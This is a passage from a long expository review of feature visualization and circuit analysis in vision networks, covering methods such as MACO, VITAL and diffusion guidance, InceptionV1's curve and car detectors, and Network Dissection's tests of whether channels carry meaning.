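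Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 class images per network. Six other classifiers assigned the intended label to 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet50V2, against 20% to 64% of the images made with the 2017 method. The difference was small on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), 313 against 318. FID measures how much a set of images differs from real photographs in another network's internal features, and lower scores mean a closer match. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict class outputs, but the 2017 method's images did not.

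Removing the mask, the crops and the noise from MACO on another transformer raised the images' class score from 5.1 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs. The MACO paper describes this as a trade-off between realism and a high score, and says that a realistic image need not explain the network. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may need a spectrum unlike that of natural images, and would then score badly on all these measures.

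MACO isn't always an improvement. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and alters it to strengthen a chosen feature. On InceptionV1, with the amplitudes fixed to the photograph's, MACO gave slightly noisier images with lower contrast than the Fourier method, and the paper describes MACO as too constrained for the task.

### Matching real activations: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match distributions of activations instead of maximizing a channel's activation. For a hidden channel, they collect the patches of training images that activate it most, then optimize an image so that the channels of earlier layers have the same distribution of activations as on those patches.

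The method compares distributions by sorting. Suppose an earlier channel has activations 0, 4, 0, 0 on a reference patch and 3, 2, 4, 3 on the image in progress. Sorting matches values by rank, so the third position, which has the largest value, gets a target of 4 and the others get 0. The mean squared error is (9 + 4 + 0 + 9)/4 = 5.5, and lowering it removes the extra copies of the feature while leaving the strongest one in place. This counters the tiling that the channel objective encourages.

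Matching alone would also copy whatever usually surrounds the pattern, such as the grass behind an animal's ear. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the target channel. The result depends on that estimate being right. They also keep a total variation penalty.

They compared four methods on class images for a ResNet50. CLIP, in the last column, is a separate network trained to match images with captions. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics but works only for whole classes.

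| Images | Correct label from the ResNet50 | FID | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |
| Real photographs | | | 69% |

VITAL scores better than MACO on FID partly because it optimizes something similar to what FID measures, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. The same concern applies to the part of their 58-person study in which participants rated how well images of hidden units resembled the patches that activate those units most. VITAL uses such patches as its references, so a high rating shows that it reproduces them well. The label from CLIP is better evidence because CLIP played no part in making the images.

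The ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made for it. In MACO's own evaluation, six networks that were not used to make the images recognized over 80%. The networks and settings differed, so both figures could be right, but such a large gap suggests that comparisons between methods depend heavily on who ran them and how.

VITAL optimizes an image to match the channel's top patches, so the result is close to a summary of dataset examples and is unlikely to show a strong stimulus that the dataset lacks. Finding such stimuli is one of the main reasons for optimizing an image.

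### Generators and diffusion models

The most realistic images come from a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe one from 2016, a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The program freezes both networks and adjusts the code h until the generated image G(h) activates the target:

h* = arg max A(G(h)) − R(h)

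Pixel-based methods tend to scatter pieces of bell pepper across the frame, whereas the generator produces whole objects with natural colours. Yet the scattered pieces might show more accurately what the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to shiny green skin, a generator trained on photographs will probably still produce an entire pepper, because that is where such skin usually occurs. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both avoided generators for this reason.

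Recent work uses diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the inputs to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, so that the resulting image raises or lowers a chosen unit's activation. One ResNet50 unit that earlier work had labelled a misleading cue for "fiddler crab" turned out to be associated with sand. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, so it can only generate images that a prompt can produce.

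Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to that limit and add the gradient of the unit's activation directly to each denoising step. They aim to draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βA(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how common an image is and β is the strength of the guidance. Suppose 99% of images give an activation of 1 and a rare kind, 1% of the total, gives 6. With β = 1, the rare kind makes up 60% of the samples. If the diffusion model wrongly estimates its frequency at 0.01%, its share falls to about 1.5%, and a person looking at a few samples would probably miss it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

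Their formula also covers the older methods. Maximizing A(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the single most probable image given a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). A total variation penalty is then an assumption that smooth images are common, and the result reflects both that assumption and what activates the channel.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people and two language models, none of whom knew which method had made the images, rated how clearly each set of four conveyed a shared idea. The people gave Zhou and colleagues' images an average of 2.9 out of 4 and MACO's images 1.9. The ratings measure whether the images suggest a clear idea, not whether that idea is the right one.

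In another experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a feature's activation and CLIP's score for how well the image matched a fixed text. As they strengthened the text guidance, the match score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and something other than the feature can determine which one appears.

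Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, generate images without using the unit's gradient. They train an autoencoder to arrange photographs by how strongly each activates a target, which may be a unit in a network or a region of a human brain. To make an image, they move a photograph's code toward the high-activation end and pass the result to a diffusion model. For seven brain regions, their images were closer to real photographs than those of an earlier diffusion method. Their images also lowered predicted activity more than the earlier method's in all seven regions, but raised it more in only three. The approach makes sense for a brain, where no gradient is available. For an artificial network, it brings back the weakness of dataset examples, because whatever usually accompanies the preferred pattern in photographs can also appear in the generated image.

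### Networks trained to resist adversarial noise

A researcher can also leave the optimization alone and change the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 on images altered to cause as much error as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error on an image x with label y, and δ for a change to the pixels no larger than ε. The network learns to give the right answer even after the worst such change.

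They then maximized individual units in the layer before the output. In a ResNet-50, each of these units is the average of one channel over all positions, so maximizing one is the channel objective. Plain gradient ascent, with no penalty, distortion or prior, gave easily recognizable patterns. For a given unit, the same pattern appeared from different starting images, including random noise, and in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary ResNet-50 gave images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image.

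This is the best evidence that a legible image can come from the network itself, although it is based on looking at examples. It also suggests that some of the noise in images from ordinary networks reflects what those networks have learned, since both networks had the same strides and pooling. But researchers can't use the robust network's images to learn what a channel in an ordinary network detects, because the special training changes what the channels learn and usually makes the network less accurate.

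### Tuning by eye

The research group Explainable Intelligent Systems objects to how researchers developed these methods. The program adjusts pixels to raise an activation, but researchers also adjust the program, keeping changes that make the images easier to understand. Because the method was selected for producing intelligible images, those images are weak evidence that the network's features are intelligible. The group compares this to a psychologist who tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. It also points out that nobody has shown that the high-frequency patterns play no part in how networks classify real photographs.

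The group still accepts feature visualization as exploratory research, which can suggest what a channel does but can't confirm it. It recommends that researchers who want to test a hypothesis fix their procedure in advance. *Feature Visualization* partly satisfies this recommendation by publishing images of every channel in InceptionV1, so readers aren't seeing only the best channels. The recipe is still a concern, because it was chosen partly for how the images looked.

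Realism scores don't answer the objection. Tuning a method to lower its FID selects for resemblance to photographs, much as tuning it by eye does. A better answer would be a test that an image could fail however good it looks. For channel 143 of mixed4a, the labels "top of a dog's head" and "fur texture" imply different responses to a furry-looking spoon. A researcher could write down such predictions from the images alone, then check them on new photographs. Another test would be to run the same method on a network with random weights. If those images were just as legible, the legibility would have to come from the method or the architecture, not from anything the network had learned.

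In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tested visualizations without relying on how they look. For each photograph, they found the six units that contributed most to the network's decision, made one MACO image for all six, and checked whether the network gave that image the same label as the photograph. The labels matched 92% of the time for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's rate rose to 99% when they used six sparse autoencoder features instead of the network's own units. The visualization method was the same in both transformer tests, so the failure depended on which units they visualized.

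## What have pictures of channels revealed inside a trained network?

Pictures of channels show larger and more specific things in each successive layer of InceptionV1. Koop's *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduces students to the subject with the opening figure of *Feature Visualization*, which labels five stages. The table lists those labels beside researchers' informal names for some individual channels.

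| Layers | Label | Individual channels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges | Stripes at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
| mixed3a | Textures | 139, dots like a pointillist painting |
| mixed4a | Patterns | 97, wavy lines; 41, frames; 143, fur |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | Parts | mixed4b 409, a dog's head; mixed4c 447, a car |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | Objects | mixed4d 479, birds' beaks; mixed4e 718, shoulders |

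The layer labels describe a general trend, but each layer contains a mixture. A whole car appears among the parts, and beaks and shoulders appear among the objects.

An optimized image can also help show what a channel detects when photographs are ambiguous. The photographs that most activate channel 409 of mixed4b show dogs' heads. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how anyone would know that the channel doesn't just detect snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The optimized image combines a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the layout of a head, which supports the view that the channel detects dogs' heads.

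### Families in the early layers

In 2020, Olah's group, then at OpenAI, sorted all 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families. A family is a set of channels in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as lines at a dozen different angles.

Most channels in the first layer, conv2d0, are colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle. The next layer, conv2d1, has complex Gabor channels, which respond to an edge at their angle whichever side is darker. Each one combines Gabor filters that are negatives of each other, much as adding the channels for −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1 gave a response to any step in brightness. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the channels detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves or corners.

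Layer mixed3a adds channels for larger curves, small circles and triangles. It also has channels that respond to black-and-white areas. Almost all the large weights into these channels are negative and come from colour detectors, so colour switches them off. The next layer, mixed3b, has channels for spirals, eyes, parted fur and the boundaries between objects.

One surprising family of channels in mixed3a responds when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts these channels with curve detectors, which physiologists had already found in animals and which anyone might expect in a vision system. Olah and colleagues think the network uses the high-low frequency detectors to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Because the pictures suggested a feature that nobody had proposed, this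 case counters the worry that people see in pictures of channels only what they already expect.

The group called its families ad hoc. It suspected that some were real groupings and regarded many others as conveniences. It studied some channels for months and others for a few minutes, and many in mixed3b had no simple description. Olah estimated that the group understood, by its own standard, about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. His total is larger than the 7,280 filters in the published design. If "early" means the first five layers, the group understood about 845 channels there and about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000, or 24%.

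### Ten channels for curves

Ten channels in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each channel to a different orientation. Olah's group expected to understand them in a week, but it took months. Curves made a good test case because they are only a little more complex than edges, and nearly everyone accepts that networks detect edges. A computer can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs.

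To call one of these channels a curve detector is to make several claims at once, which the group separated:

- Causality: the channel responds to curves themselves, and not to something that often appears with them.
- Generality: it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: it has no second, unrelated function.
- Family: the channels together cover every angle.

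Feature visualization gives good evidence that curves cause the ten channels to activate. Optimizing an image for any of them produces curves at that channel's angle, and the optimizer had no photographs to copy curves from. It also gives some evidence that the channels respond only to curves, because optimizing with the diversity term still produced only curves, whereas it produced cats, foxes and cars for channel 55 of mixed4e.

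A picture of what activates a channel most wouldn't reveal whether the channel also responds moderately to something quite different. If the channel detects curves, the picture also can't show how far a curve can differ from the ideal before the channel stops responding.

The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the group called combing. Their cause is still an open question. They might reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or they might be a side effect of how the network computes lines. They appear in curve channels from many networks, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of InceptionV1.

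### Photographs across the whole range

The group studied channel 379 most closely. Its output is positive in about 11% of cases, and higher values are exponentially rarer. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually well below the threshold for responding.

The group sampled photographs at every level of activation, including negative values before the ReLU. The highest values came from curves resembling the channel's picture. Weak positive values came from curves that were too flat, slightly off the preferred angle or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. The response therefore fades gradually as images look less like the picture, which the picture alone could not show.

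To check this impression, one researcher labelled more than 800 images as curve, imperfect curve, curve at an opposing angle or no curve, without seeing the activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the channel. This is a concern because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones.

Frequency alone may be the wrong measure, since a large activation affects the next layer more than a small one. Suppose a channel outputs 10 on each of 90 images and 300 on each of 10 others. Those 10 images are a tenth of the cases but account for 3,000 of the total output of 3,900, or 77%. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of channel 379's total output.

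The other 45% is a large share for a channel that is supposed to have one function. The group attributed it to labelling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and no longer trusted his judgement of faint curves. The group also made a second kind of picture, showing which mixed3a features contributed to the channel's response to a particular photograph. In many of the doubtful cases, these pictures contained subtle curves.

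However, that check isn't independent of the channel. Each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight, and the channel's largest weights lie along a curve, so the picture tends to show a curve. Labels from several people who didn't know the hypothesis would be more convincing. The photographs do rule out the simpler mistake of taking the channel for a clock detector. Many of the strongest examples are clocks, but the contributions came from their curved rims.

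### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Clear curves are rare in photographs and aren't labelled with an angle and a radius, so the group drew curves and varied both. Some of these drawings activated a channel up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings that activated it most had about the same angle and curvature as the optimized image. Changing the colour or filling made little difference, and these results are the main evidence for generality.

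The group also used the drawings to test whether the channels respond to any shape at the right angle. A sharp corner produced some activation when one of its sides lay along a channel's preferred curve, and more when both sides fitted the curve reasonably well. Rounding the corner into an arc raised the activation. Straight edges in a narrow range of angles also produced some activation. These partial responses make sense if the channel adds up pieces of a curve, because a corner or an edge supplies some of the pieces.

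In the same experiment, changes in angle or curvature that a person would barely notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. The channel detects curves, but its exact activation is not a reliable measure of how good a curve is.

To test the claim about the family, the group rotated photographs that activated one channel and recorded the activations of all ten. Each channel's tuning curve, a plot of its activation against angle, was a smooth bump around its preferred angle. As the image turned, one channel faded and the next became active. If the preferred angles were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart.

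The angles that InceptionV1's curve-detecting channels respond to aren't evenly spaced. Olah and colleagues wrote that the channels together cover all 360 degrees, but tests with drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Channels that respond to curves at two angles help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find curve features that no single channel represents.

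*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) represents curves with a single block of several directions. The block covers every angle continuously, while each channel covers only a narrow range. On this account, each of the ten channels does detect curves, but as a fragment of one representation of angle. This also explains why some curve channels respond the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees, since a component of the block repeats every 180 degrees.

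### The weights that build a curve

The tests so far probe a channel from outside, but the weights show how the network computes the channel's output. The mixed3b curve detectors get their main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, each connected through a five-by-five grid of weights.

When the earlier and later channels prefer similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with zeros or small negative weights around it. Each positive weight means that a short piece of curve at that spot counts as evidence for the longer curve. When the channels prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues also found that the pattern rotates with the later channel's preferred angle. Such an orderly pattern would be hard to explain if the label "curve" only happened to fit the chosen photographs.

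Weights can provide evidence about a channel's purity that no collection of images can, because they constrain its response to images that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation in the large weights, but they didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for. A single curve detector has 6,400 weights, 25 for each of the 256 channels in mixed3a. If 6,000 of them were only 0.01, their combined effect could still be as large as that of 60 weights of 1. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say they don't know how much of a channel's behaviour depends on these small weights.

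The group then tried to build curve detectors without training. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, following the group's account of how the trained network detects curves. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the hand-written channels respond much like the trained ones to drawn curves across a range of angles and radii.

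Writing the channels by hand is a demanding test, because a serious misreading of the weights would probably have produced channels that behaved differently from the trained ones. The test shows that the algorithm the group described is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 may still use more than that algorithm, since the small weights might matter on photographs even if they make little difference to clean drawings. A stricter test would put the hand-written channels into InceptionV1 and measure how often it still classified photographs correctly.

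*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) relies less on a person's reading of the weights, because it removes connections automatically while trying to preserve one channel's response to chosen images. In a channel that responds to circles and arcs, the responses to arcs at different angles depended on different sets of weights, while the responses to arcs of different sizes at the same angle depended on the same set. This fits the idea that the network assembles round shapes from curve detectors that each respond most strongly to a particular angle.

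### How to read the car detector

In this literature, a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. When the features are channels, the pictures serve as labels for the circuit's nodes. Voss and colleagues compare the pictures to variable names in a computer program, which are easier to work with than numbers but don't describe everything a variable does.

Channel 447 of mixed4c responds to cars. Three of its main inputs are channels 237, 373 and 491 of mixed4b, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window channel are positive near the top of the grid, and those from the wheel channel are positive near the bottom. The weights below are invented and use only three rows per grid, but they follow the same pattern.

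| Place in the grid | Windows | Car body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the upper left means that a window at the top is evidence for a car, and the −2 below it means that a window at the bottom is evidence against one. Suppose each input has an activation of 1 wherever its pattern appears, and the channel subtracts 3 before the ReLU.

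| Image | Sum | Car channel |
|---|---|---|
| Car: windows at the top, body in the middle and bottom, wheels at the bottom | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Bicycle: wheels at the bottom | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Office block: windows in all three rows | 2 + 0 − 2 − 3 = −3 | 0 |
| Upside-down car: wheels at the top, body in the top and middle, windows at the bottom | −2 + 0 + 1 − 2 − 3 = −6 | 0 |

The channel therefore responds to how the parts are arranged, not just to their presence. If this reading is right, turning a photograph of a car upside down should sharply reduce the activation.

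The choice of inputs could bias such a reading, because a person picks the few that make sense. As a check, Voss and colleagues make one feature visualization at each position in the grid for the weighted mixture of all the input channels. For the car channel, the resulting images show windows above wheels. However, one image may not capture a position where several unrelated things support the channel.

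In the later layer mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, and it has no car channel as pure as the earlier one.

### Dogs that face left and right

The circuit for dogs' heads runs through four layers. It has separate channels for left-facing and right-facing heads, and the two sets inhibit each other. Later channels combine them and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this, because a network could respond to dogs facing both ways just by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

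The weights show position as well as direction. Channels that detect a head with a neck are excited by head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Where the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads join, the areas of positive weight extend in a different direction for each, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

Olah reports an experiment that tested part of this account, in which removing the channel for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. This goes further than the evidence for curve detectors because it connects the interpretation of one channel to the network's classifications, but it is a single example from a talk.

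### Where the weights mislead

A circuit is harder to read when its channels are more than one layer apart. In that case, researchers multiply the weights along each path between the channels, add up the products and ignore the ReLUs in between. Voss and colleagues call the result "expanded weights".

Expanded weights can be misleading. For example, a later channel that adds the outputs of the filters −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1 responds to brightness rising or falling, because the ReLUs stop a negative value in one channel from cancelling a positive value in the other. But the later channel's expanded weights are the sum of the two filters, which is 0, 0, 0, so a researcher who looked only at those weights would conclude that brightness has no effect on the channel.

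The same thing happens in InceptionV1. Channel 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, with the detail on either side. Channels two layers back that respond to fine detail can strongly affect it, yet their expanded weights are nearly zero. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient for particular images instead, because it accounts for which ReLUs are active.

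### The claims of *Zoom In* and the main objection

Olah and colleagues drew on these cases to propose three general claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, and researchers can study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

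"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, speculative. It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The curve detectors and the car circuit support the claims about features and circuits in particular cases. The paper has only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. This is mainly that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in several other convolutional networks.

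They said better evidence would show the same pattern of weights as well as the same features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes close to providing such evidence for curves. It traces how a vision transformer produces a feature for the upper half of a curve. It finds that line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors to produce the feature. The sequence resembles the one in InceptionV1, although the two networks have very different designs.

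Critics could object that this kind of research is qualitative and selective, since a person has to judge what the pictures show and the published examples are among the clearest. Channel 406 of mixed4a, for example, looked like a detector of upward curves with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such a label can be subjective.

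Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells was also qualitative. More importantly, they argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, and the prediction can fail. They accept that each claim covers much less than the behaviour of a whole network, but hope that many small claims will eventually add up to larger ones.

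This reply answers the first half of the objection better than the second. Someone who labels a channel by looking at pictures can still test the label with drawn curves or edited weights, as the group did. But passing those tests doesn't show how many other channels would pass. The ten curve detectors make up less than 1% of the channels in the first five layers, and the group chose them partly because they were easy to test. Readers can look up the strongest connections of any channel in those layers, which guards against selective display, but only a random sample of channels would show how typical the good cases are. Distill, the online journal that published the work, asked readers to treat it as early-stage exploratory research.

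Analysing a network by hand is also laborious. In 2020 Olah said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and listed larger models as an open challenge. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis of weights and activations impractical for large vision models and automates the search for circuits. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds small sets of connections that a vision transformer uses to recognize a particular class, and uses them to steer the network's output.

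*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) is closer to the method behind the car detector. It reads connections between concepts directly from learned weights, so the same diagram applies to every image. But its nodes are features that an additional network has learned, rather than the vision transformer's own units.

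## Why should a channel carry a meaning when other directions might not?

Accounts of the curve detectors and the car circuit treat single channels as the parts of a network that carry meaning, but linear algebra gives no reason to expect this. At each position, a layer with 256 channels produces a vector of 256 numbers, and the axes used to describe a vector are a convention, like the direction of a map's grid lines.

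Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate the problem with a two-layer network that has no ReLU. It multiplies its input x by weights W₁ and then by weights W₂. If the first layer also rotates its output by O, and the second layer starts by reversing that rotation, the result is the same:

W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The two versions give the same output for every image, but their channels have different values. One version might have a channel that responds only to wheels, while in the other every channel responds slightly to wheels and to much else. Their errors are equal, so training to reduce the error can't favor either one.

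### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, checked whether single units are special in real trained networks. For a direction v, they looked for the images x that maximize

φ(x) · v

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations. To study a single unit, v has a 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest. For a random direction, every unit gets a random weight. They used images that the networks had not trained on, both for handwritten digits and for AlexNet, the 2012 classifier of which CaffeNet is a version.

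"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that the top images for random directions seemed to share a theme, just as those for single units did. It concluded that this kind of analysis can't distinguish a single unit in a high layer from a random mixture of units. If so, a picture of a channel is no more informative than a picture of any other direction.

But they judged this by looking at the images, without independent raters or a count of how many directions had a theme. The test is also easy to pass. When one photograph scores highly along a direction, so do others that the network represents in nearly the same way. The top few photographs for any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another.

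### Scoring a channel against labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this kind of inspection with a calculation. They merged several collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image.

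To score one channel against one concept, their program does the following:

1. Run the Broden images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call this region M.
4. Compare M with L, the region that Broden labels with the concept.

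The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the two regions share by the area that either one covers:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same type as the concept. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the channel is matched to the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so ten channels that detect dogs add only one to the score.

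The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If M and L each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77, because 77 / 1,923 is just over 0.04. But the method is strict for concepts that cover many pixels. M covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so if grey fills 20% of them, a channel that responds only to grey can score at most 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, and fails. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

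They also asked people to check the labels for channels in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For each channel, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the program, and others from people who had described the same channels earlier. The percentages below cover only the channels that people had been able to describe.

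| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Raters accepted the human phrase | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Raters accepted the program's label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The program's labels are most reliable in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and even there raters rejected nearly three in ten.

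### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used this score to compare two explanations for why channels are interpretable. The first is that most directions in activation space correspond to some concept, so any set of axes would reveal about as many concepts as the channels do. The second is that such directions are unusual, and training aligns them with the channels.

They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5, so that each new channel was a random mixture of all the old ones, and scored the mixtures in the same way. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations also reduced it, and larger ones reduced it more. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and reports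 a drop in both.

The rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the rest of the network can begin by reversing it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the later layers can also learn from rotated output. They froze the convolutional layers, rotated their output, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. A layer can therefore lose most of its readable channels and remain just as useful for classification.

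This counts against the conclusion Szegedy and colleagues drew. If random directions were as meaningful as channels, the count should have stayed about the same. One of the rotated directions also suggests how looking at top image patches could have misled them. Its top patches looked like a consistent set of heads, so someone who saw only those would have called it a head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was low.

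*Feature Visualization* reconciles the two results by reporting, from experience, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do. The paper displays hand-picked random directions, so its pictures show that some are interpretable but do not show how common these are.

The rotation test compares channels with random directions, which is a weak standard. A random direction in a layer of 256 channels typically gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, so it blends everything the layer detects. A mixture of two or three well-chosen channels can be much more specific. In *Feature Visualization*, for example, adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produces a direction for black-and-white mosaics. Bau and colleagues themselves expected some concepts to align with combinations of several channels. If a network stores more features than it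 has channels, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls superposition, no set of axes can have a separate axis for each feature.

So the test rules out the idea that all directions are equally readable. It doesn't establish that channels are the most readable directions.

### What ReLU does to an axis

The usual explanation for the channels' advantage is that ReLU acts on each of them separately. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and which numbers are negative depends on the axes. Suppose a layer has two channels and represents one feature as (0, 1) and another as (0.4, 0.6). The table shows the results with and without a 45-degree rotation before the ReLU.

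| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Original values after ReLU | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Rotated values | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.14, 0.71) |
| Rotated values after ReLU | (0, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |

Both features pass through the ReLU unchanged if they aren't rotated first. After the rotation, they come out identical, so later layers cannot distinguish them. The rotation preserves the distance between the features, but the ReLU then sets to zero the only coordinate in which they differ.

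The example shows that a network with ReLUs can't freely swap its axes for others, as the purely linear network could, but it doesn't show that each feature gets its own axis. The second feature lies between the two axes, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged because neither of its coordinates is negative. Merging two inputs isn't always a fault, either. A car channel can give zero for both a bicycle and an office block because the difference between them is irrelevant to detecting cars.

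The network could also avoid the loss by adding 1 to both coordinates before the ReLU. The rotated features would then be (0.29, 1.71) and (0.86, 1.71), and both would pass through the ReLU unchanged. But the layer would again be linear on these inputs, and the choice of axes matters only to the extent that the network uses its ReLUs to set values to zero.

Brown and colleagues tested the same idea on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated a layer's values before its ReLU, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. The later layers couldn't undo the rotation. When the researchers did this to one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if they had frozen those layers with random weights.

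Brown and colleagues' result is consistent with the harmless rotation in Network Dissection because the two experiments rotated at different points. Bau and colleagues rotated after the ReLU, where the next step is a weighted sum whose weights can be adjusted to compensate. Brown and colleagues rotated before the ReLU, so it deleted different information.

ReLU can't fully explain why channels are readable. A network has the same ReLUs before and after training, but in the scene-trained AlexNet, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. The training task also matters. Zhou and colleagues examined a network trained to add colour to grey photographs, and almost none of its channels detected colours, since its input contained no colour.

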